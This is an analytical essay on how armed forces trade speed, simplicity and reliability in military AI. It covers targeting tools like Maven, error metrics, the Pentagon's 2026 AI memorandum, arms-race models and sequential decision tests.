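# Trade-offs between simplicity, speed and reliability in military AI systems

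## What do speed, simplicity and reliability mean in military AI?

Military AI is software that armed forces use to find targets, plan attacks, intercept missiles and steer vehicles or munitions with little or no human input. Armed forces want these systems to act fast, run on simple equipment, give the operator little to read and be right. These demands conflict because the usual ways of making a system right more often (adding a sensor, another check or a human review) take time or add parts.

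*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives a small-scale example of the conflict. A submarine scans the surface through its periscope mast, and recognition software marks three vessels, labelling two as civilian. The third is close and heading for the submarine, and the software gives it ambiguous scores of 28% for "training ship", a broadly civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one. The officer opens a second view that highlights the parts of the image that contributed to each score, zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and orders a dive to avoid a collision.

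The scene is invented, but the scores come from a classifier applied to a photograph of a real whaling boat. The second look takes time, and the highlighted view is one more thing to build and read. A simpler tool would print only the top label. Here that label would have supported the right decision, with a lead of eight percentage points. If the scores had been reversed, the crew might have attacked a fishing boat. If the vessel had been a patrol boat on an attack run, the main danger would have been the time spent zooming in.

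### Four kinds of system

Writers on military AI often apply a criticism of one system to another that works quite differently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sets out to correct this habit. Four kinds of system matter here.

Decision-support software analyses data and recommends targets or plans, while a person formally decides. When it fails, it gives bad advice, such as a wrong name on a target list or an estimate that leaves out the civilians in a building. Wood and colleagues give the example of a speech-analysis tool that could flag a harmless local expression as suspect because nobody trained it on the dialect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that the harm is indirect, since someone has to believe the output and act on it.

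Target recognition finds and labels objects in camera, infrared or radar images, and often feeds the results to a decision-support system. It can mislabel an object, such as by marking a tractor as a missile launcher, or miss a real launcher. An operator can reject a wrong label, but a missed launcher is much harder to notice.

An automated air defence system detects and tracks incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire interceptors at them. It fails if it launches an interceptor at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or if an attacking missile gets through.

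Autonomous vehicles and munitions carry out part or all of a mission without further human input. The most limited form is "last-mile" autonomy, in which a person sets the task and the software completes the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. The most autonomous systems include aircraft that plan their own missions, and swarms. A vehicle may lose its way, or a drone in a swarm may behave unpredictably after losing contact with the rest. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it.

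The same equipment can move between these groups. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, where a person orders the launch, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that settings and orders determine what a system is as much as hardware does. Decision-support software is also gradually shifting from one group to the other. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir's platform can already operate with an operator approving the target and the software connecting the sensor to the weapon.

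### The targeting cycle

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Deliberate targeting applies when there is time to include a target in a plan. Dynamic targeting applies to targets that turn up too late to be included, some of which are fleeting. A guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff lists six phases for planned operations: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available means, the commander's decision, the attack and an assessment.

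Soldiers call the dynamic version the kill chain. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, lists its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, puts most of them on one screen, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the sequence from public demonstrations. Image-recognition models find a possible target in satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around it. The staff fix its position and track it if it moves. To target it, a user compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and picks one. The user then orders the strike, and the same video feeds are used to assess the result.

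Speed here means the time from the first step of targeting to the strike. Each step uses the output of the one before, so if nobody questions a false detection early on, it will look like an established target by the last steps.

### Counting errors

Recognition software gives each object a confidence score and nominates as targets those that score above a threshold. A false positive is a non-target that the software nominates, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. Recall is the share of real targets it nominates. Precision is the share of its nominations that are real targets. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets it nominates. Accuracy is the share of all objects it sorts correctly.

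Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | System that nominates nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets nominated | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Real targets missed (false negatives) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Non-targets nominated (false positives) | 198 | 20 | 0 |
| Non-targets left alone | 9,702 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
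| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | 31% | 75% | undefined |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

A system that nominates nothing reaches 99.0% accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy of the system that finds 90 of the 100 targets. This happens because accuracy counts every barn and lorry the system correctly ignores, and these far outnumber the targets. A commander also can't tell from accuracy which kind of error to expect. The two thresholds differ by 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, but at the lower one more than two in three nominations are wrong, while at the higher one the system misses 40 targets.

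Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how rare targets are. If the lower-threshold system is used in an area where only 10 of 10,000 objects are real targets, and its recall stays at 90% and its false-positive rate at 2%, it will find 9 targets among about 209 nominations. Its precision drops from 31% to 4% with no change in the software. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026), a civil study of software that looks for ocean waves in satellite radar data, addresses this by measuring precision at the share of positives expected in service.

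Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. The wave study uses a threshold of 0.935, which favours precision while keeping recall at 0.80 or above. It favours precision because a false positive wastes an expert's time, while a chance miss usually turns up when the software processes the data again. An air-defence crew cannot assume that a missed missile will be detected later. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) notes this constraint in radar, where detection and false-alarm probabilities limit each other in practice. To reduce both errors, designers need a better sensor, a better model or more time to look.

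Published figures also need careful reading because the same term can stand for different quantities. Engineers often report recall as the "probability of detection". *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that this figure ignores false positives and can make a detector look better than it is in noisy scenes. In infrared small target detection, the "false-alarm rate" is the area of false detections divided by the area of the image, so several small false alarms may count for less than one large one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, uses the term for the share of non-targets wrongly marked as targets. It also reports that recent work relies mostly on accuracy and on average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall. Because average precision covers many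 thresholds, it reveals little about performance at the single threshold a fielded system uses.

A system is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, of all the objects to which it gives a score of 28% for some class, about 28% should belong to that class. Neural networks are not automatically calibrated, so developers have to test and adjust them. Calibration matters on the submarine because the software warned the officer only when no score stood out. An overconfident classifier might have given "patrol boat" a score of 90%, and the officer would have received no warning.

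### Reliability, its limit and the margin

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. A reliability figure has no clear meaning without those conditions and that time. Blanchard and Bruun, who draw on an international technical standard, also define reliability for a given environment and amount of time.

Reliability can depend heavily on the environment. *AegisBench* (2026) measured how well detectors find people in aerial search-and-rescue images. Every model had a recall above 0.74 in clean images, but recall fell to zero for all of them when the images lost 4.5 stops of exposure, which leaves about one twenty-third of the light. These were not military systems, and the darkening was a controlled change to the images, but any camera-based recogniser depends on light.

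The longer a system runs, the more likely it is to fail at least once. If it has a chance *p* of failing in any hour, and failures are independent from hour to hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^*t*. When *p* is 1%, that probability is 79% after a day and 49% after three days. Real failures are rarely independent, since nightfall or smoke degrades every image at once, so the formula is a first approximation and its result can be too high or too low.

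The reliability limit is the point in load, running time, speed or unfamiliarity beyond which the error rate exceeds what the task allows. The margin is the distance between that point and the conditions in which people use the system. Suppose a rescue team needs a recall of 0.6, and its detector drops below that figure at three stops of lost light. A crew that flies at dusk with one stop lost has a margin of two stops. An hour later, it may have none because the light has faded, even though the software is unchanged. *AegisBench* therefore recommends that developers report recall for each named condition, at the threshold the system will use in flight, and that the aircraft detect during the flight when it has entered a condition that makes its detector unreliable.

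Unfamiliarity is harder to measure than light. The submarine's classifier was trained on twenty classes from a database of fighting ships, and its makers suspect that the training data included no whaling boats. The published size of the training set for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, is more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues convert this into less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough. The conversion is rough, as they partly concede, because the developers probably chose the frames carefully. But even a large number of frames doesn't show where the system's limit lies, because that depends on how many kinds of terrain, weather and camouflage the frames cover.

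### Simple design and simple display

A simple design has few parts, rules or computations. Older decision-support tools are often simple. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can check the calculation by hand. With models that learn from data, even specialists may struggle to trace how an input led to an output.

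A simple display gives the operator few things to read and decide, but the system behind it can be very complex. In Maven, the clearest case, users see one map, whereas staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The version used by the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has grown considerably since. Trials have simplified the display further. Rozouvan describes a soldier approving and passing on targeting information by phone or tablet.

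A display like this saves time, but it can leave out information an operator would need to catch a mistake, such as which sources a label is based on or how close the second-best label came. The submarine software instead gave the officer more to read when its scores were weakest. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it cites in support measure speed, targets struck and staff numbers, not errors.

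### The iron triangle

Weapons buyers have their own version of the trade-off. *Distribution Comparisons of EAC Cost Growth*, in a US journal on defence procurement, names cost, schedule and performance as the "iron triangle" of programme management. *The New Iron Triangle*, a 2026 essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the three cost, speed and capability, and says a programme can optimise at most two. In one of its examples, the US Navy chose speed and low cost for its Littoral Combat Ship, postponed early trials, and got delays, overruns and ships that could not do their main job. In another, the F-35 fighter programme put capability and speed ahead of cost, and by 2024 deliveries ran an average of 238 days late. Both programmes missed goals they had put first, so giving up one goal does not secure the other two.

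For AI, ARI proposes a new triangle of speed, capability and reliability. It leaves out cost because AI services are inexpensive by military standards: the Pentagon's contracts with leading AI laboratories are worth nearly $200 million each for a year, compared with more than $19 billion for the 191 F-35s delivered in 2025. ARI uses "reliability" to mean the testing and assurance that a system behaves as intended nearly all the time, which is the work behind the probability defined above. It argues that the Pentagon is giving up reliability for speed and capability, citing a January 2026 memorandum on "wartime speed", and presents the Patriot friendly-fire cases as a warning.

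Cost has probably not dropped out of the trade-off. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, according to CSIS, and thorough testing is also expensive. Susanna Blume, a former head of cost assessment at the Pentagon, wrote in CNAS's *The Ever-Changing, Unchanged Defense Acquisition System* (2026) that buyers must still trade speed, cost and quality against one another. ARI's charge that the Pentagon neglects reliability is also open to dispute, since *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, finds that American procurement favours measures of accuracy and reliability over speed of deployment and cost per effect. ARI and the article may be describing different purchases, since ARI relies on strategy papers and AI contracts, while the article starts from cheap Russian attack drones.

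ARI rejects the idea that reliability conflicts with speed. It argues that a fast targeting system with many false positives is not capable, and that early testing saves rework later. Its evidence is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and IT operators in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. The example shows gains in security and in how soon software reaches its users, but includes no figures on wrong target nominations. Deciding quickly under threat is a different kind of speed, and testing helps with it to the extent that it tells an officer which scores are safe to act on without a second look.

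## Why do armed forces ask for speed, and what is the case for accepting errors?

Armed forces want faster systems because missiles arrive within minutes, targets drive away, jamming cuts the link to operators, and sensors collect more than analysts can read. Commanders also want to decide before their opponent does. Acting first is a choice, but commanders cannot extend the deadlines imposed by missiles and moving targets. A crew that waits for certainty about an incoming missile may be killed, whereas a strike on a bunker can usually wait a day.

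### Physical deadlines

An incoming missile sets the hardest deadline. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the Earth's curve hides it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in just over 90 seconds. In that time the crew has to classify the missile, decide whether to fire, and launch an interceptor early enough to hit it well away from the ship. Large attacks leave even less time for each missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war that began on 28 February 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

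The deadline is less strict when the target is a mobile launcher. If the launcher drives off unobserved at 40 kilometres an hour, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres of open ground. Keeping it in view with a drone removes much of the time pressure, so the time available depends partly on what aircraft the force has in the air.

When jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, it can attack, circle or turn back, and whoever programs it decides which. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy for US warships and Marine units that requires language models and AI agents to keep working when jamming cuts communications. These systems have to work independently of headquarters, but they need to act quickly only when the target will be gone before the link returns.

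### Choices of tempo

Sensors collect more data than analysts can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Marine colonel Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, recalls that before such tools, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

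A backlog of unread images does harm only when one of them shows something that will soon matter. Software that gathers the data saves staff hours, which a commander can use to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets.

The US campaign in Iran settled at a high tempo of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS. Many targets in such a campaign are fixed sites. They can't move away, but there is still a case for hitting them quickly, because a missile site left standing can fire the next day. Ten days into the war, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and drone attacks by 83%. The drop fits the argument for tempo, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed, or how much of the drop came from Iran running low on missiles or holding them back.

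One side's speed can also pressure the other to act faster. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. If rivals reason the same way, each side speeds up because it expects the other to. The doctrine also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

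### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did this with roughly 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

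Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The corps achieved the result in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The Iraq cell worked against an enemy who hid and shot back. Probasco doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell.

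The headcount probably also overstates the labour saved, because some of the work that staff officers did in 2003 has moved to people outside the cell. At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises to teach them and fix problems.

Army leaders hope to have firing units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco reports no trial of this goal.

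Cooper made a broader claim in a March 2026 video, saying that advanced AI tools can turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He named no system or process and gave no accuracy figure. He did say that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Speeding up one step of the targeting cycle shortens the whole cycle by a smaller factor. Suppose a strike takes six hours from detection to impact, four of them spent searching through data. If software cuts the search to ten seconds, the search is over a thousand times faster, but the strike still takes about two hours, so it is only three times faster. The obvious place to save more time is then the remaining two hours, when people check the target.

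CSIS also cites an anonymous official's estimate, from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS gives no method for either number. Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system performed in Iran. So the public evidence that Maven saves time is fairly good but imprecise, and none of it measures errors.

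### The January 2026 memorandum

The official US case for speed is in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In this memorandum of 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word or estimate either risk. He also applies the claim to very different tools, so it covers mistakes in travel requests as well as mistakes in target lists. One of the memorandum's seven "Pace-Setting Projects" gives three million staff access to commercial AI models, and another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain.

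The memorandum contains several specific orders on speed:

- The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) must set metrics for "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time, and report on them monthly.
- Each project must give a first demonstration to users within six months.
- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers a schedule that allows the newest models to be in service within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
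- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute.

The CDAO must also measure usage and "mission impact", and funding decisions about tools are to be based mainly on these metrics. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* goes too far in claiming that success under the memorandum depends on the rate of adoption and not on reliability or performance. A system that keeps nominating the wrong targets ought to score badly on mission impact. But Hegseth leaves that measure undefined, and it will not reflect errors if the CDAO simply counts targets struck.

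Hegseth writes that the department must "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and other policies that inhibit rapid fielding. Read generously, this could mean removing whatever delays testing. But the end of the sentence groups testing with policies that slow fielding, which suggests that testing is itself a blocker. This second reading is more worrying because the board can waive requirements.

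The 30-day target puts pressure on testing even if nobody waives any test requirements. An error rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next, so testers have to start again with each release. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of cases, they need about 300 independent trials without a failure. For fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000. A computer can test a model on 3,000 images in an afternoon, but trials with real crews, weather and jamming take much longer.

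### What has changed since January

No amendment to Hegseth's January memorandum appears to have been published, but later documents have changed the policy around it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It calls for faster adoption but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and to be tested for these qualities. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard test methods jointly with the intelligence agencies. Once the new guidance is out, Hegseth must bring all relevant policies into line with it, presumably including the January memorandum.

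Commentators disagree about the direction of NSPM-11. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) compares it with the Biden-era memorandum it replaced and describes a shift from governance first to speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) compares it with the free hand that the Trump administration first gave technology firms and describes a more cautious turn. Klare's reading fits better alongside Hegseth's memorandum, because Trump lists testing among the duties of the armed forces rather than among the obstacles.

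Pentagon practice has also been less one-sided than Hegseth's language. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules in effect since September 2026 classify AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Hegseth's message has not changed, however. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

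The office that carries out the memorandum is now called the Super Intelligence Office and says its existing programmes continue. It now discloses less about itself, so outsiders will find it harder to learn who is responsible for an error. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website lists only its two top officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven.

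### Do rivals set the pace?

Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than error depends on three premises: rivals field AI quickly, delay leads to deaths, and using the systems reveals faults that laboratory tests miss.

The evidence on rivals is mostly about intentions and institutions. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how the Chinese state uses special projects, competitions and procurement to turn civilian AI into military capability. It presents the American projects as an attempt to overtake China by learning and replacing tools faster. This makes the premise plausible, but procurement that can spread AI quickly may still spread systems that work badly.

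Official policy elsewhere doesn't endorse Hegseth's trade-off. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. Such papers are partly diplomacy and are weak evidence of what the Chinese army fields. The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Britain also wants speed, and its 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027. Unlike Hegseth's, British policy doesn't specify in advance whether speed or reliability should give way.

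Even if rivals do move fast, copying them may be a mistake. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but he worried that fear of falling behind would lead states to cut testing short and field unsafe systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that superiority does not guarantee security. Complex and novel technologies produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and openings for sabotage, and a military that hurries them into service will at times lose control of what it has built, even if it is ahead of its rivals.

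*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of this kind of pressure, in which *n* teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

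When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more than losing. The cost is a less safe system in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team wins anyway. The two effects balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

with *s* capped at 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80% although every team is acting sensibly by its own lights.

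The model only partly fits target recognition, because it assumes that a disaster ruins everyone, while a wrong strike mostly harms the people it hits. A state that mislabels civilian cars abroad suffers less of the harm than a team in the model would, so it has less reason to be careful, although it would suffer nearly all of the harm if its air defences shot down its own aircraft. Wars are also seldom decided by who fields a system first, so being a few months late rarely means losing.

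Better safety tools may not solve the problem either. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager et al., 2022) models the choice between safety and performance. In the model, making safety easier to achieve can fail to reduce the total risk, because competitors use the gain to build more powerful systems. The military equivalent would be a commander who gets a more accurate target-recognition system and responds by approving strikes faster.

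### Does delay cost more than error?

Delay can lead to deaths. At least seven American troops died in the first days of the Iran war, some of them in a drone attack in Kuwait. If a better defensive system had been ready but still awaiting certification, the delay would have been part of the cause. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the argument for speed relies on cases like it. NSPM-11 adds that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians, in which case delay would also harm civilians.

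Let *B* be the monthly benefit of a new system over the one it replaces, and *H* the extra harm that its untested faults cause each month. Fielding it six months early gains 6 × (*B* − *H*), so early fielding is right when *B* is larger than *H*. Accepting some errors is a reasonable position because the old system makes errors too, and only the extra ones count.

In practice *H* is hard to know before testing, since the purpose of testing is to find it. It may also stay small for months and then become very large, if every copy of the software has the same fault and one unfamiliar situation triggers it in all of them. *B* depends heavily on why speed is needed. For a ship with 90 seconds to stop a missile, a faster system may determine whether the crew survives. For a staff working through a list of fixed buildings, the benefit is more strikes per day, and waiting a few months does less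 harm. Hegseth's sentence is persuasive for the ship but needs much more evidence for the staff.

Speed can also increase *H* by giving the enemy more to exploit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* responds to calls for acceleration by arguing that moving too quickly without safeguards exposes weaknesses that adversaries can use. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, participants worried that systems deployed at scale could outpace the institutions that govern them and spread the systems' vulnerabilities. They also questioned whether a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage.

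Suppliers and the Pentagon disagree about who should make this judgement. Anthropic, whose language models Maven has used, says the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In his memorandum, Hegseth orders contracts that allow "any lawful use", which would leave the decision to the Pentagon. The Pentagon knows its missions better than a supplier does, but a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks that a Barrier Removal Board can't waive.

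### Does use reveal faults that testing misses?

This is the best supported of the three premises. Soldiers using Maven in exercises noticed that a recognition algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also found that operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. Ukraine has made a policy of learning this way. In 2025 the state-backed defence technology group Brave1 announced "Test in Ukraine", a scheme in which foreign manufacturers send weapons to the front and receive reports on how they performed.

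But users find some faults much more easily than others. An operator can easily tell when a drone has crashed. An investigation after a strike may reveal a false positive, but a missed target may never be discovered. The organisers of an exercise can count the misses because they know where every practice target is, which nobody knows in a war. Combat use therefore gives designers plenty of feedback on breakdowns and false positives but very little on recall, the share of real targets that a system detects.

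When designers learn from errors made in combat, someone also suffers the consequences of those errors. This is easier to justify for a reconnaissance drone that loses its way than for a system that selects people to attack.

Maven's early history suggests that users and testers can work at the same time. The programme ran a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match regular exercises. It also hired a separate company, the MORSE Corporation, to test the system continuously. A 90-day cycle is fast for defence procurement, but it is three times as long as the 30 days Hegseth allows for putting a new model into service.

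## How does a shorter decision time change the number of errors?

A crew with less time usually gets fewer looks at a target, and each lost look makes a mistake more likely. The number of additional mistakes depends on how many looks the crew had to begin with, how rare real targets are and how many decisions it makes in a day. A simple model can relate these factors to the number of mistakes. Its numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

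### Fewer looks

Suppose a sensor takes repeated readings of an object that is equally likely to be a missile launcher or a lorry. Launchers give an average reading of +½ and lorries −½. Each reading contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who takes a single reading, then calls the object a launcher if the reading is positive and a lorry if it is negative, will be wrong 31% of the time.

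Averaging several looks cancels out some of the noise. If the noise is independent from look to look, the average of *n* looks has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. The operator makes a mistake when noise pushes that average across zero, which is ½ away from the true value, or √*n*/2 standard deviations. The probability of error is therefore

Φ(−√*n* / 2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Four looks give an error of about 16%, nine give 6.7% and 16 give 2.3%.

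If each look takes five seconds, 16 looks take 80 seconds. Halving the time to 40 seconds leaves eight looks and raises the error rate to 7.9%, more than three times the rate with 16 looks. Halving it again doubles the error rate to 16%. Halving the time therefore causes a larger relative increase in errors when the crew starts with more looks. A crew that decides after two looks is already so inaccurate that cutting its time further can add few errors.

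People show a similar pattern. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of experiments, beginning with one from 1911 in which people judged which of two lines was longer. Their accuracy varied systematically with the time they took. In the models that best fit such data, people collect evidence until it reaches a threshold, which they lower under time pressure.

### Stopping early on clear cases

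Taking a fixed number of looks wastes time on obvious objects. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that avoids this by checking after every look whether the evidence is strong enough to decide. The software calculates how many times more probable the readings so far would be for a launcher than for a lorry. With an error limit of 5%, it stops when this ratio reaches 19 to 1 (95% to 5%) in either direction.

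In the example, each reading adds its value to the natural logarithm of the ratio, so the software only has to keep a running sum and stop when it rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94. Readings of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 add up to 3.1, so the test would end after three readings. If the readings hover around zero, the test continues.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer looks on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, give formulas for the reduction compared with a test that uses a fixed number of looks. With a 5% error limit, the example needs about 11 looks if the number is fixed and about 5 on average if it isn't. The formulas treat evidence as a continuous stream, so the average is slightly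 higher with separate looks. When both kinds of error have the same limit, the reduction is always between 36% and 75%, and it grows as the limit gets stricter, from 41% at a limit of 20% to 58% at a limit of 1%.

Designers can therefore make a system about twice as fast on average without adding errors. But about one case in twelve still needs more than 11 looks. These are the cases with ambiguous objects, where a deadline would cut the looking short.

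Commanders also seldom want both errors to be equally rare. Suppose they accept missing 10% of launchers but want to attack no more than one lorry in 1,000. A fixed test then needs 19 looks at every object. Wald's test needs an average of about 5 looks to dismiss a lorry and about 12 to confirm a launcher, so it saves the most time on the objects that commanders don't want to attack. Doerks and colleagues show that when the two error limits are very small and unequal, the saving on the kind of object that takes longer to identify can shrink to almost nothing.

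Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best rule for making a decision when the deadline is uncertain. The decision-maker should demand strong evidence at first and accept progressively weaker evidence as time runs out. Late decisions are therefore less reliable than early ones, even if the crew follows the rule perfectly.

This result holds only if missing the deadline is at least half as bad as making a wrong decision. If it is less bad than that, as it may be with a fixed building, a crew that is still unsure should let the deadline pass.

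Stopping early is also worthwhile only if the time saved is useful. According to *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), if the only goal is to reach a conclusion by a fixed deadline, the best test for normally distributed readings never stops early. A crew with a single object to classify and nothing to gain from firing sooner should therefore use all the time it has, but a crew facing a second missile behind the first needs the time that an early decision saves.

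### How mission benefit moves the threshold

More looks make the crew surer, but it still has to decide how sure is sure enough. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a real target. Let *B* now stand for the benefit of one correct strike, and *C* for the cost of a wrong one in the same units. On average a strike gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*, so it is worth making when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

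If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability threshold for striking is 0.90. If the mission benefit of a correct strike doubles, the threshold falls to 9/11, or about 0.82. Strikes that only just pass the threshold then go wrong 18% of the time instead of 10%, although the software hasn't changed.

Halving *C* has the same effect as doubling *B*. Steven Feldstein, a researcher quoted in a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, said the Israeli army appeared to have lowered its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties during the Gaza war. Lowering that threshold corresponds to a smaller *C* in the formula.

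The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to weigh civilian lives and military gains in the same units. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed this kind of software in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace the human judgements that the law requires, such as whether an attack on a person or object is lawful. A threshold can filter nominations, but a strike on a target that meets the threshold may still be unlawful.

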